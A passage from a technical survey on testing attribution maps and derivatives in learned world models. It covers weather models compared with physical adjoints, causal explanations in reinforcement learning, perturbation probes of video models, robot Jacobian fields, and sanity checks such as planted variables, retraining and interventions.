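In a chaotic system, multi-step derivatives grow even if the model is perfect. One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. The derivative is 2 for each step and about a million over 20 steps, but the 20-step derivative is accurate only for changes much smaller than a millionth. For a change of 0.001, it implies a shift of about 1,000, although the number always stays between 0 and 1.

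The atmosphere is chaotic too. Vonich and Hakim got different forecasts when they ran GraphCast repeatedly from identical data, because the graphics processor's calculations weren't exactly repeatable. In one ordinary forecast, the squared error doubled about every 1.4 days, or grew by a factor of about 140 over ten days. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) examines how errors in forecasts of Hurricane Ian depend on the initial conditions 6 to 12 days earlier. The sensitivity to winds in the middle of the lower atmosphere grew and spread upwards into the stratosphere. The paper describes this as unsurprising, because small early changes can move the storm a long way.

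The most sensitive region can also depend on the size of the change. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) uses a learned weather model to search for the change in initial conditions that most affects a five-day forecast of the cyclone Chanthu. When the search allowed larger changes, the change it found covered broader and more distant regions. A derivative describes only the limit of very small changes, so it could miss some of those regions.

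Learned models may also be less sensitive to tiny changes than they should be. In slides for a climate research meeting, Hakim (2025) notes that learned models are clearly chaotic but, unlike physical models, show no fast initial growth of errors. A derivative can therefore be correct even if it is large, or too small even if it looks moderate.

### Comparing learned weather models with physical ones

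Weather forecasting is a good test of multi-step derivatives because meteorologists have long calculated them from physical models. They use an adjoint, a program that carries derivatives backwards through a linearised version of the model, from a forecast quantity to the initial conditions. The weather studies involve no actions, so they test only how the state affects later states. The physical models are also imperfect, so a mismatch between their derivatives and the network's doesn't always mean the network is wrong.

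Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, compared GraphCast and NeuralGCM with the adjoint of a physical model, MPAS-A, over six hours. They changed the west–east wind at one point in the core of a jet stream. The change spread downstream in both GraphCast and MPAS-A, but GraphCast also kept a strong change at exactly the original point, which MPAS-A did not.

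They worked backwards to find what determined the temperature at that point. In MPAS-A, it depended on temperatures upstream six hours earlier, whereas in GraphCast the only earlier temperature that mattered was the one at the point itself. GraphCast's sensitivities to wind had roughly the right pattern and size on the map but were noisy in the vertical. Its sensitivities to humidity were about ten times as strong as MPAS-A's.

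Tian and colleagues checked GraphCast's derivatives against small changes to its input, so these patterns aren't calculation errors. The response that stays in place may occur because GraphCast predicts a change and adds it to the current state, which leaves a disturbance where it is unless the network has learned to cancel it. The extra sensitivity to humidity is harder to judge. Some of it could be real, because the adjoint of MPAS-A leaves out processes such as convection, through which humidity has much of its effect.

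NeuralGCM, which combines a physical core with neural networks for processes such as cloud formation, did better. It showed the expected upstream sensitivities, though with noise at some heights, especially in temperature. Tian and colleagues suspect the neural networks cause the noise.

Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, judged another model, SFNO, more favourably. They ran SFNO for six six-hour steps on Xynthia, a storm that hit Europe in 2010, and differentiated the predicted kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay with respect to the weather 36 hours earlier. An earlier study had done the same with the adjoint of COAMPS, a physical model.

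The two sets of maps were very similar. Both showed a narrow band of moist air west of Portugal as the main source of the storm's growth, and both had the same S-shaped pattern in the north–south wind. SFNO's maps were coarser and had lower peaks. The researchers compared them by eye, because the two models differ in initial data, variables and resolution.

Two of SFNO's patterns looked wrong. The storm's winds depended on humidity high in the atmosphere, for which the researchers know of no physical reason. The winds also depended very strongly on geopotential, a measure of the height of a pressure level, which partly masked the effects of the other variables. Geopotential largely follows from temperature and surface pressure, so these inputs may be redundant, like the arm's joint angles and tip position. COAMPS doesn't have geopotential among its state variables, so the comparison can't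 show how much of the effect should be attributed to it.

Baño-Medina and colleagues also changed the initial weather in the direction of the derivatives, by at most about 1 degree in temperature and 1 metre per second in wind. The kinetic energy over the bay rose by up to 70 m²/s², and reversing the changes lowered it by about as much. This symmetry suggests that the derivatives are still a fair guide to the effects of realistically sized changes after 36 hours. The surface pressure responded less than in the physical model.

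The two studies may disagree partly because they use derivatives to examine different quantities. Tian and colleagues looked at the temperature at a single point, where noise is easy to see, while an average over the Bay of Biscay would smooth out some of the noise. Each study also relies mainly on one weather situation.

### A comparison with matching equations

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, removed the main weakness of these comparisons. They simulated a layer of fluid heated from below and trained four networks on the results. They computed the correct derivatives with an adjoint of the same simulation, so any mismatch had to come from the networks. The predicted quantity was the average temperature in a small region 20 steps ahead.

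The table ranks the networks by how accurately they forecast the whole fluid. Pattern similarity is 1 for a perfect match with the adjoint and 0 for an unrelated pattern. Derivative error is the size of the difference between the network's map and the adjoint's map, divided by the size of the adjoint's map. All figures are approximate averages over 20 test simulations.

| Network | Forecast rank | Pattern similarity | Derivative error |
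|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | 0.3 | 2 |

Three of the four networks had derivative errors above 1 on average, which is worse than a map of zeros would score. Yet all four forecast well, with errors below about 12 per cent even after 100 steps. The Swin Transformer had the second-best forecasts, but its derivatives matched the adjoint no better than those of the worst forecaster. Its derivative map had scattered positive and negative spots where the true map had a continuous band, mostly of one sign.

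Chen and colleagues also tested changes of realistic size. Each network's derivatives predicted that network's response well, but the response differed from the simulation's. They hypothesize that the design of each network explains the differences. They don't report how much of the error was already present after one step, so we can't tell how much of it comes from compounding.

For El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, no matching adjoint exists. Chen and colleagues therefore used three indirect checks on the derivatives of CTEFNet, a network that predicts a temperature index for the next 24 months from 12 months of ocean and atmosphere data. The derivatives were similar across 11 El Niño events, correctly predicted how the network responded to larger changes, and matched known precursors, such as westerly winds over the Pacific and cooling in the tropical North Atlantic.

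These results are encouraging, but a network that had learned only correlations could pass all three checks. For example, if Atlantic cooling and El Niño had a common cause, the cooling would still be a reliable precursor. Chen and colleagues describe the match with known precursors as consistency rather than direct validation.

### Improving a ten-day forecast

Adjoints usually work only for forecasts shorter than about five days, because they assume that changes grow linearly. Vonich and Hakim went further by using GraphCast's derivatives repeatedly to study the extreme Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021. They calculated how the error in a ten-day, 40-step forecast depended on the initial conditions, adjusted those conditions slightly to reduce it, and repeated this up to 100 times.

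The forecast error over the region fell by more than 90 per cent. The adjustments were at most about 1 degree in temperature and 1 metre per second in wind, comparable to ordinary measurement error. The same procedure improved forecasts up to about 23 days ahead. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports that Vonich and Hakim have since used GraphCast's derivatives to find systematic corrections to initial conditions, which reduced ten-day errors by 86 per cent.

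The large improvement shows that the derivatives were useful for changing GraphCast's own forecast, but the real heatwave may not have depended on the adjusted features, since the adjustments could also compensate for GraphCast's mistakes. To check for this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to Pangu-Weather. Its forecast also improved greatly, although it was still 3 to 5 degrees too cool in places. They concluded that the adjustments mostly corrected errors in the initial data.

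In *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*, Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with eight learned models and found that their accuracy varied widely. They also ran 1,000 slightly different forecasts with NeuralGCM and found that more than one set of initial conditions led to an accurate forecast. They suspect that errors in the models and in the initial conditions cancel. This makes the Pangu-Weather result less convincing, especially as learned weather models usually train on the same historical dataset and may share some of its errors. Vonich and Hakim didn't compare their derivatives with an adjoint, so we can't tell from the heatwave study whether the patterns were physical.

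### From derivatives to causal chains

A total effect is a single number, but someone who wants to know why an agent took an action may want to see the intermediate steps. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, use a learned forward model to build explanations that show these steps. They first find the causal graph with conditional independence tests, much as Causal Dynamics Learning does. This assumes that the next-state variables don't affect one another within a step, so the sampling interval must be short enough for that to hold.

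The method then trains a network with attention for each output. The attention weights indicate how much the output depends on each state variable under the chosen action, and the method removes arrows whose weights fall below a threshold. To explain an action, it runs a rollout with the agent's policy, links the graphs of successive steps, and highlights every path from the action to a reward.

In a task based on the game StarCraft II, the agent's reward is the number of soldiers (marines) it produces. One chain explained why the agent built supply depots, which a player needs before building barracks. Two steps later the number of barracks rose from one to three, and after four steps the number of marines rose from zero to six. In a lunar landing task, a chain linked the engines to the craft's velocities, and the velocities to its angle and its distance from the target.

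Yu and colleagues tested the graphs in an artificial environment with misleading correlations. Their method classified 99.3 per cent of the dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0 per cent when they searched for a separate graph for each action and 90.0 per cent when they relied on attention alone. With attention alone, the chains in the StarCraft task included false claims, for example that supply depots increase by themselves over time. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations help people understand or predict an agent.

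Some true links were also missing. The StarCraft graph had no arrow from the number of workers to money, although workers collect the money. The agent had rarely tried building more workers, so the data contained too little evidence of the effect. The attention weights also depend on the action but not on the state. With two carts on a track, the weights would be the same whether or not the carts were touching, so a chain could show a collision that never happened.

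A highlighted path doesn't give the size of an effect either. Later actions also contributed to the increase from zero to six marines in the rollout. To isolate the first action's contribution, one can replace that action, run the rollout again and compare the results. Yu and colleagues propose a similar comparison for explaining why an agent didn't choose another action.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculate total effects on an agent's decisions. In their example, a policy decides how much to water a crop. Humidity affects the decision both directly and through the crop's weight. Suppose one unit of humidity changes the watering by 0.5 directly and changes the crop's weight by 0.2, and each unit of weight changes the watering by 0.3. The total effect of humidity on watering is then 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.56.

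For equations that aren't linear, Wang and colleagues work out the noise in the recorded case, raise the humidity slightly, and recalculate every variable that depends on it, using the same noise. The total effect is the change in watering divided by the change in humidity. They apply the same procedure to earlier states and actions. The method requires a known causal graph and noise that is added to each variable.

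The total effect also depends on whether later actions can respond. Wang and colleagues include the agent's actions as variables in the graph, so their totals cover effects that pass through its later decisions. Yu and colleagues' chains have no arrows into later actions, so they leave those effects out. If the later pushes on the cart stay fixed, the effect of one extra unit of push on its position grows by 0.01 at every step, without limit. If the operator keeps braking at u = −2v, the extra velocity shrinks by a fifth at each step, and the effect on position never exceeds 0.05. For planning, as before, the later pushes should stay fixed.

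## Applying attribution to models that predict images

Many world models predict video frames instead of named quantities such as a cart's velocity. A colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, so the Jacobian from one frame to the next has almost 39 billion entries. A bigger problem than the Jacobian's size is that few of its entries can be used to answer a causal question.

### Pixels and internal variables

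Suppose a camera films a red cart that moves five pixels to the right in each frame. A perfect model predicts each pixel of the cart in the next frame by copying the colour five pixels to its left in the current one, so the derivative of the predicted pixel with respect to the copied pixel is 1. This derivative shows where the colour came from, but not why the cart moved. Changing one pixel is like putting a speck of paint on the cart, whereas moving the cart changes hundreds of pixels at once.

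Comparing the frame with a reference input has a similar drawback. A black rectangle over an obstacle doesn't remove the obstacle from the scene, and the model may treat the rectangle as another object. To find out whether the obstacle matters, an analyst has to replace it with the track it hides.

Other world models compress each frame into a short list of internal variables and predict those. One variable may combine information about several objects. For example, a model of two carts at positions x₁ and x₂ might learn the variables z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Moving either cart forwards by 1 raises z₁ by 1, so an attribution score for z₁ doesn't show which cart moved.

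An analyst who knows the carts' positions in some frames can work out that x₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/2 and x₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/2. If a push raises both internal variables by 1, the converted scores are 1 for the first cart and 0 for the second. Without this conversion, the scores for z₁ and z₂ have no meaning outside the model. The conversion can also add errors, as it did in Gaggar and colleagues' test of action effects.

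### Tracing motion with a marker

*Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (Bear, Feigelis and colleagues, 2023) uses the speck of paint with a network trained on pairs of video frames a short time apart. The network receives the whole first frame and about 1 per cent of the second, in small square patches, and predicts the rest of the second frame. Since the first frame already shows what everything in view looks like, the patches from the second mainly provide information about how things have moved.

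To find out where a point went, an analyst takes three steps:

1. Add a small coloured marker to the first frame at that point.
2. Predict the second frame with and without the marker, revealing the same patches both times.
3. Subtract one prediction from the other. The largest difference shows where the point ended up.

If the difference has no clear peak, something probably hid the point. Sometimes a revealed patch covers the place where the marker should land, so Bear and colleagues average over several choices of patches. A marker can also look too unnatural for the network to move it correctly. Making the marker infinitely small turns the procedure into a derivative, and doing this for every point gives the pixel Jacobian. An analyst can therefore read optical flow, the movement of each point between two frames, from an attribution map.

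### How accurate the motion readings are

Unlike most attribution scores, these readings can be checked against known correct answers. The TAP-Vid DAVIS benchmark consists of real videos in which people have marked where chosen points go. Two later methods, both improved versions of the procedure, were tested on it.

In *Self-Supervised Learning of Motion Concepts by Optimizing Counterfactuals*, Stojanov, Wendt and colleagues (2025) introduce Opt-CWM, which uses a small network to adapt the marker to each spot. They train this network without labelled motion. A second network must predict the next frame from only the first frame and the motion estimates, so bad estimates lead to bad predictions.

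*Taming generative video models for zero-shot optical flow extraction* (Kim, Aw and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that outputs a probability distribution for each patch. Its method, KL-tracing, looks for the patch whose distribution the marker changes most, measured by KL divergence. It can detect a marker that doesn't appear in the predicted image but makes the prediction less certain.

The table compares both with the original procedure and with two specialised optical-flow networks. SEA-RAFT learned from labelled motion, mostly in simulated videos, and SMURF learned without labels. The share of correct points is an average over several error tolerances.

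| Method | Points correct | Average error in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure, red marker | 26.3% | 23.5 |
| Opt-CWM | 64.8% | 8.7 |
| KL-tracing | 65.2% | 11.2 |
| SEA-RAFT | 58.7% | 20.2 |
| SMURF | 44.2% | 27.3 |

On Kubric, a benchmark of simulated videos, SEA-RAFT located more points correctly than either new method. Simulated videos resemble its training data.

The choice of marker makes a large difference to accuracy. Changing only the marker, Stojanov and colleagues got 36.3 per cent of points right with a red square, 47.4 per cent with a green one and 58.6 per cent with the learned marker. Because the prediction network was the same each time, a poor reading doesn't prove that the network has failed to learn the motion.

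The same caution applies to comparisons between video models. Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two video generators, Stable Video Diffusion and Cosmos, using 3 per cent of the DAVIS benchmark. The average error was 74.8 pixels for Stable Video Diffusion and at least 35.4 for Cosmos, compared with 5.1 for KL-tracing on their preferred model. Stable Video Diffusion regenerates the whole frame from a shared internal code, so adding a small marker also changes unrelated parts of the picture. Cosmos fills in a frame from top left to bottom right and can't easily use patches scattered across it. Both models may represent motion well in a form that this procedure can't detect.

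Training also affects how well the procedure works. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. Revealing 10 per cent of the second frame removed 90 per cent of the prediction error, so a few patches carried most of the information about motion. They then trained a version that saw the same total amount of information, split equally between the two frames. The two versions were similar in a direct comparison of their internal features, but the perturbation readings from the second were drastically worse.

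### Finding objects by moving a patch

To find the extent of an object in a single image, Bear and colleagues copy one patch of the object to a slightly different place in an otherwise blank second frame. The network then predicts the rest of that frame. If the patch comes from a cup, the network usually moves the whole cup. They take the pixels that move between the original image and the prediction to be the object.

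The copied patch is evidence about the second frame, although it looks like an intervention on the cup. The patch and the prediction belong to the same moment, unlike the inputs and outputs of an ordinary forward model. If a hand is holding the cup, the network may predict that the hand moved too, because cups seldom move by themselves. That prediction is sensible, but it infers the cause from the effect, since the hand moves the cup.

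Camera movement is a confounder in this procedure. A patch can shift because the object moved or because the camera did, and camera movement shifts everything else too. Bear and colleagues therefore trained another version that also receives measurements of the camera's motion. Setting that input to zero nearly always confined the predicted movement to objects. To separate objects that touch, they mark some patches as moving and others as still. They also combine the results of many different movements, because things that move together once may not always do so.

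Aw and colleagues tested object extent on SpelkeBench, a benchmark that defines an object as a distinct, bounded thing of any category. The network trained on children's videos roughly matched versions of Mask2Former, which learned from a large set of labelled images, and did slightly worse than SAM2, which learned from even more human labels. This is good evidence that the network groups pixels sensibly, but weaker evidence about causes, because things can move together for several reasons.

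Aw and colleagues' test of simple physics comes closer to a causal question. The network receives an image of a hand and one or two objects, along with a few patches that show where the hand goes next, and has to predict what happens to the objects. It was right nearly every time in almost all five categories, which include pushing one object with another and moving the lower of two stacked objects. The standard was lenient, though, since a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting image was. They also found that some of the network's attention consistently followed the hand. But attention weights did not reliably detect influence even in tests with known objects, so the predictions are the stronger evidence.

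Newer models treat motion as a separate variable. *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (Kotar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extracts optical flow, depth and object segments from a video model, then continues training the model with these as extra inputs and outputs. *Ψ-0.6* (2026) extends this approach to language. Given an image and an instruction to move something, the model predicts the optical flow and then the resulting frame. *FlowBench* (2026) describes questions that require a model to simulate such a movement before answering. An attribution score for an object's movement would be easier to interpret than one for a pixel, although the model could still confuse causes with effects.

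### From motor commands to points on a robot

The network in *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks*, which learns from videos of random commands, avoids the problem of meaningless variables because it relates motor commands to points on the robot's body. For a point x in three-dimensional space and a camera image I, the network estimates a matrix J in

δx = J(x, I) δu

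where δu is a small change in the commands and δx is the movement of the point. For a robot hand with 16 motors, each point has a matrix of three rows and 16 columns, and each column gives the effect of one motor.

Training used two to three hours of video per robot from 12 cameras. The researchers let the robot settle after each command, so the matrix describes where a point comes to rest, not how it moves on the way there. After training, the network needs only one camera.

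For their most direct check, the researchers used the 16-motor hand, where the known geometry of the joints gives an exact Jacobian. The learned and exact directions of movement differed by 7 degrees on average. However, the researchers aligned the two sets of directions before comparing them, which would hide any rotation error shared by all the learned directions. The angle also doesn't show whether an effect has the right size.

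They also used the learned matrices to control the robots. The hand reached its target poses to within 3 degrees per joint and 4 mm per fingertip. A soft, wrist-like robot came within about 7 mm of its target even after the researchers attached 350 g of weights that were absent in training. However, feedback can hide errors in a Jacobian. If the model predicted every effect to be twice its true size, the controller would correct only half of the remaining error at each step, but less than 1 per cent of the original error would remain after seven steps.

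An experiment with a reduced version of the method shows why the number of cameras matters. The network received measured depth as an input, but its training probably included too little information from other viewpoints, and it mixed up the effects of different motors. The full method still struggles when the camera can't see something important. For example, a walking robot's leg moves the body only if the foot is on the ground, and an outside camera may not show whether it is.

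### Attention over objects

Another solution is to divide the internal variables among objects. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) presents STICA, an agent whose world model represents each frame as several groups of variables, called slots. The model can turn each slot back into a picture, so an analyst can see which object it represents. But the slots come out in a random order, so averaging the third slot's scores over a recording could mix a button with an obstacle unless the analyst first matches the slots between frames.

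STICA also has what Nishimoto and Matsubara call causal attention. A small network gives each object a score p between 0 and 1 for its relevance to the task. The part of the agent that chooses actions then multiplies its attention to the object by p and rescales the weights. Attention between two objects with scores p and q is multiplied by pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This factor is 0.82 if both scores are 0.9, but 0.18 if one is 0.9 and the other 0.1. The researchers fixed this pattern of influence in advance, and the agent learns only which objects are relevant.

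STICA averaged 11.9 points on eight navigation tasks, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3, a leading agent that does not represent objects separately. Nishimoto and Matsubara tried removing the causal attention on two tasks, and performance dropped substantially on both. In pictures of the attention weights, the weights are concentrated on the target button or goal area when the agent estimates future reward.

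This evidence supports the claim that the mechanism helps the agent learn, but it doesn't establish that the scores identify causes. Nishimoto and Matsubara explain that they use "causality" to mean dependency between variables, not causal inference. The special attention is also in the networks that choose actions and estimate reward, not in the world model, so at best it shows which objects influence the agent's decisions. It provides little evidence of how the objects influence one another. One could test even the narrower reading by removing a high-scoring object from the simulator and seeing whether the agent acts differently.

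### An agent inside a simulated game

An agent's decisions also affect what it sees later. If it presses a light switch, the light changes its next image, but this effect passes through the room, and ordinary gradients can't be computed through a room. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished and undated draft, proposes replacing the environment with a neural network. The researchers trained a network to simulate the video game CoinRun, with a fully trained agent inside it whose weights they kept fixed. Gradients can then be computed backwards through both the agent and the simulated game, from an action to earlier images and earlier actions.

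In one example, just before the agent jumped, a buzzsaw on the screen contributed to its decision to jump. The researchers also tried to interpret the agent's internal variables. Most single neurons were hard to interpret, but combinations of neurons that tend to be active together seemed more meaningful. To test this, the researchers replaced the combination associated with buzzsaws with the one associated with boxes, which are safe to land on. According to the draft, the agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often, but the statistics are still missing.

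If the results confirm this, the swap would be good evidence about what those internal variables do in the agent. It wouldn't test the gradients through the game, which depend on how well the simulator responds to changes. The researchers removed the game's backgrounds to make it easier to simulate, and the simulated game still sometimes continued after the agent reached the coin that should end it. They also always used the agent's most probable action, so the simulations leave out anything it does only occasionally.

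## Checking an attribution map against interventions and known structure

An attribution map doesn't come with an error rate, so the analyst has to estimate one. A sensible procedure has five steps:

1. Add some variables that the actions certainly don't affect and some that they certainly do, and see how the map scores them.
2. Retrain the model with other random seeds and see which scores hold.
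3. Compare the scores with those from other attribution methods.
4. Retrain on shuffled targets and see whether the map survives. It shouldn't.
5. Change an action in the simulator or on the robot, and compare the measured effect with the predicted one.

The first four steps need only the recordings and some computing time. They can reveal a bad map, but only the fifth step compares the model with the system.

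### Why changing the model's input isn't enough

A common way to check a score is to change an input and see whether the model's output changes as the score implies. This confirms only that the score describes the model. The score from the false cart model, v' = −0.4u, would pass, because raising the push by 1 lowers the predicted velocity by 0.4, as the derivative implies, even though it would raise the real cart's velocity by 0.1.

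The same limit applies to *CAG-WAM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which has a robot's model predict one future with a candidate action and another without it, and calls the difference in value between them the "causal action gain". Subtracting the second future removes whatever would have happened anyway, but both futures come from the model, so the false cart model would again give a gain in velocity of −0.4 for a push of 1. By contrast, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) edits a model's internal state, lets the model continue from there, and judges the result against a trajectory from the simulator.

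### Planting variables with known effects

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested attribution methods on photographs of birds. They gave each photograph one of two labels at random, then altered every photograph that had one of those labels, for example by blurring part of it or adding a watermark. Only the alteration could reveal the label, so an accurate network had to use it. Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95 per cent accurate.

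A correct map for these networks would put nearly all of its score in the altered region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent when the region covered 40 per cent of the image, compared with 40 per cent for a random map. No method was reliable across all types of alteration, and the maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of any attribution method on models that must use known features. *AttributionLab* (2023) later extended the idea to fully synthetic tests, which are less realistic but leave no doubt about the right answer.

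Planting variables is easy with a forward model because the analyst can compute them from the existing recordings. For the cart, a planted variable affected by the push u might follow w' = 0.9w + 0.02u plus noise, so the correct derivative of w' with respect to u is 0.02. Adding several such variables with weaker and weaker effects shows how small an effect the map can detect.

The unaffected variables should include some that are hard to reject. A copy of the velocity from a different run is easy to reject because it is unrelated to the current pushes. A noisy clock, like some of the distractors that Liu and colleagues used, is harder to reject if the operator tends to push more towards the end of a run, because the clock then correlates with the pushes.

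The highest score among the unaffected variables can also serve as a threshold. Suppose the analyst plants 20 of them and puts all variables on the same scale. A real variable that was also unaffected, and otherwise similar, would score above all 20 by chance about one time in 21. Larger maps need more planted variables because each cell is another chance for a false finding. The arm's map had 184 cells, so this threshold would produce about nine false findings even if no action affected anything.

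If the map gives a high score to a planted variable that nothing affects, the analyst shouldn't trust similar scores elsewhere. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The planted effects are simple arithmetic, so a map that finds them could still miss a brief contact. A hidden cause may also link the real variables in a way that no planted variable imitates.

### Retraining and comparing methods

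Zhou and colleagues also showed why one training run isn't enough. They edited beer reviews so that only the articles ("a" or "the") in the first half of each review revealed its label. In the first run, the network's attention fell almost entirely on those words, as it should. When they trained the network ten more times, the pattern disappeared. Over all 11 runs, the informative articles received an average of 15.9 per cent of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. The network was more than 97 per cent accurate in every run.

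Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, found a similar problem in world models of soft objects. Subramanian trained models with and without the action as an input, using four seeds for each. After ten predicted steps, the model with the action had lower error for two seeds and higher error for the other two. With only one seed, the action could have appeared either to help or to hurt.

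An analyst should therefore report the range of each score over, say, ten seeds. A score that changes sign between seeds is not evidence of an effect in either direction. Models trained with different seeds can share an error, so retraining on data from a different operator or day is a harder test.

Comparing attribution methods is of limited use, because they can disagree about a perfect model, as they did for the pusher and the block, or agree about a bad one, since they are all applied to the same function. The comparison is most useful when only one action differs from the reference. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and exact Shapley values should then all equal the change in the prediction, so a mismatch suggests a calculation error, such as using too few points along the line for integrated gradients.

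### Shuffling the targets

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether image attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised them. A map that explains learned relationships should change greatly in both tests.

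Plain gradient maps changed when layers of the network were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained network.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores no longer matched those in the original map. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the method multiplies a gradient by the input, so the input's pattern shows through.

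In a forward model, an input 10 units from its reference value will usually get a larger attribution score than one 0.1 units away, even if the network is untrained. An analyst who looks only at the ranking could mistake the distance from the reference for a learned effect.

Later work mostly applied these tests to more methods and networks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomizing the weights does change the maps from DeepLIFT and from its SHAP version, the method used for the arm. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used random weights to test the maps of a new image classifier, but none of the three papers tested a forward model.

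One can run the test on a forward model by shuffling the recorded changes in state among the transitions and retraining. The scores for the actions should then shrink towards zero, or at least lose any consistent pattern. If the network adds its output to the current state, shuffling the changes is better than shuffling the next states, because that addition would survive the shuffle.

This test can't distinguish causes from coincidences. In the timer and lamp example, shuffling destroys both the push's correlation with the lamp and its real effect on velocity, so both scores collapse and both attributions pass. The test rules out only maps that come from the network's design or the scale of the inputs.

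### Changing the system

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) looked at how researchers used saliency maps (attribution maps drawn over an image) to explain agents that play video games. It found 46 claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with more direct experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues tested claims based on attribution maps by changing the game itself. In Breakout, a map may highlight a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and a popular interpretation is that the agent has learned to aim the ball through it. When they mirrored the bricks, the highlight didn't follow the tunnel to its new position. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the map often highlighted the displayed score. Resetting, randomising, freezing or counting down the score reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the highlight hardly changed. Moving enemies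 closer to the player had almost no effect on how strongly the map highlighted them.

Atrey and colleagues changed the game's state because blurring or recolouring pixels can create images the game would never produce. They conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. They studied agents' decisions, so their results don't show how often attribution maps for forward models mislead, but the same kind of test works for both.

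*Causal Reasoning in Simulation for Structure and Transfer Learning* (Lee, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses interventions to find relevant variables without attribution scores. Its method, CREST, sets up a random scene in a simplified simulator and finds controller settings that complete a task. It then changes one variable, runs the same settings again, and counts the variable as relevant if the robot now fails.

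With ten blocks on a table, CREST reduced 70 variables to five: two position coordinates for each of the two blocks to be stacked, and the height of the lower one. In artificial tests with known answers, it found every relevant variable and included irrelevant ones only when noise disturbed the actions. On a real robot, a policy given only the five variables placed the block accurately enough in nine of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for a policy given all 70.

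CREST detects a narrower range of effects than an attribution map does. A heavier block might make the arm sag slightly, but CREST would classify weight as irrelevant if the stacking still succeeded. Its results also depend on the simplified simulator, which has to include every variable that matters.

Newer studies compare a model's predicted effects directly with measured ones, as Gaggar and colleagues did, by running a simulator from the same saved state once with each of two actions. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, also save the details of current contacts and the state of the random-number generator, then confirm that repeating an action gives exactly the same result, since noise could otherwise be mistaken for an effect.

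In a typical comparison, *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* restores a simulated robot to the same point in each of 100 runs, gives it a forward or sideways command, and compares its velocity over the next second with its velocity when all commands are zero. Learned models then predict these responses.

In Subramanian's test, replacing the action with one from another run changed the models' error on the recorded outcome by less than 0.04 per cent. The models may have ignored the action, or the action may have hardly mattered. The simulator showed that both were partly true. In 41.5 per cent of the pairs, the two actions moved the object so little that the resulting observations were identical. In the 579 pairs with the clearest differences, the models' predictions changed by only about 7 per cent of the correct amount with one seed and 15 per cent with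 another.

A fair test requires interventions that the model was not trained on. Resani and Shi also use pairs of simulated runs for training, which reduced errors in predicted effects, but a model's accuracy on its training pairs is weak evidence of its accuracy on other actions. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses no outcomes from such pairs for training or model selection.

The size of the intervention should match the change the score describes. A small change in the push tests a derivative, and a switch from the reference push to the actual one tests an integrated-gradients score for the push alone.

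A model can predict the total effect of an action correctly and still get the path wrong. In an artificial system of four linked objects and three irrelevant variables, Resani and Shi trained a model to choose where the action enters. The model chose an irrelevant variable in every test case. Training it on measured effects didn't help, because later parts of the network could pass the effect on to the right object. Checking a path requires measurements at short intervals, or interventions that hold the intermediate variable fixed.

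### Testing on a real robot

Nobody can restore a real robot to exactly the same state, so the analyst has to repeat each action many times and compare averages. Suppose an action moves a cube 1 cm farther than doing nothing does, and the cube's final position varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Measuring the effect with a standard error of 0.25 cm takes 128 attempts with the action and 128 without it. The order should be random, so that a warming motor or a draining battery doesn't affect one group more than the other.

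Testing in a simulator is easier, but the simulator may be wrong about friction or contact. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends making the same intervention in simulation and on the physical apparatus and checking that the results agree. It also suggests modelling the difference between the apparatus's commanded and actual behaviour. For a robot arm, that means recording both the commanded and the actual movement. The arm study couldn't separate the two because of how it defined an action.

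### A weak check

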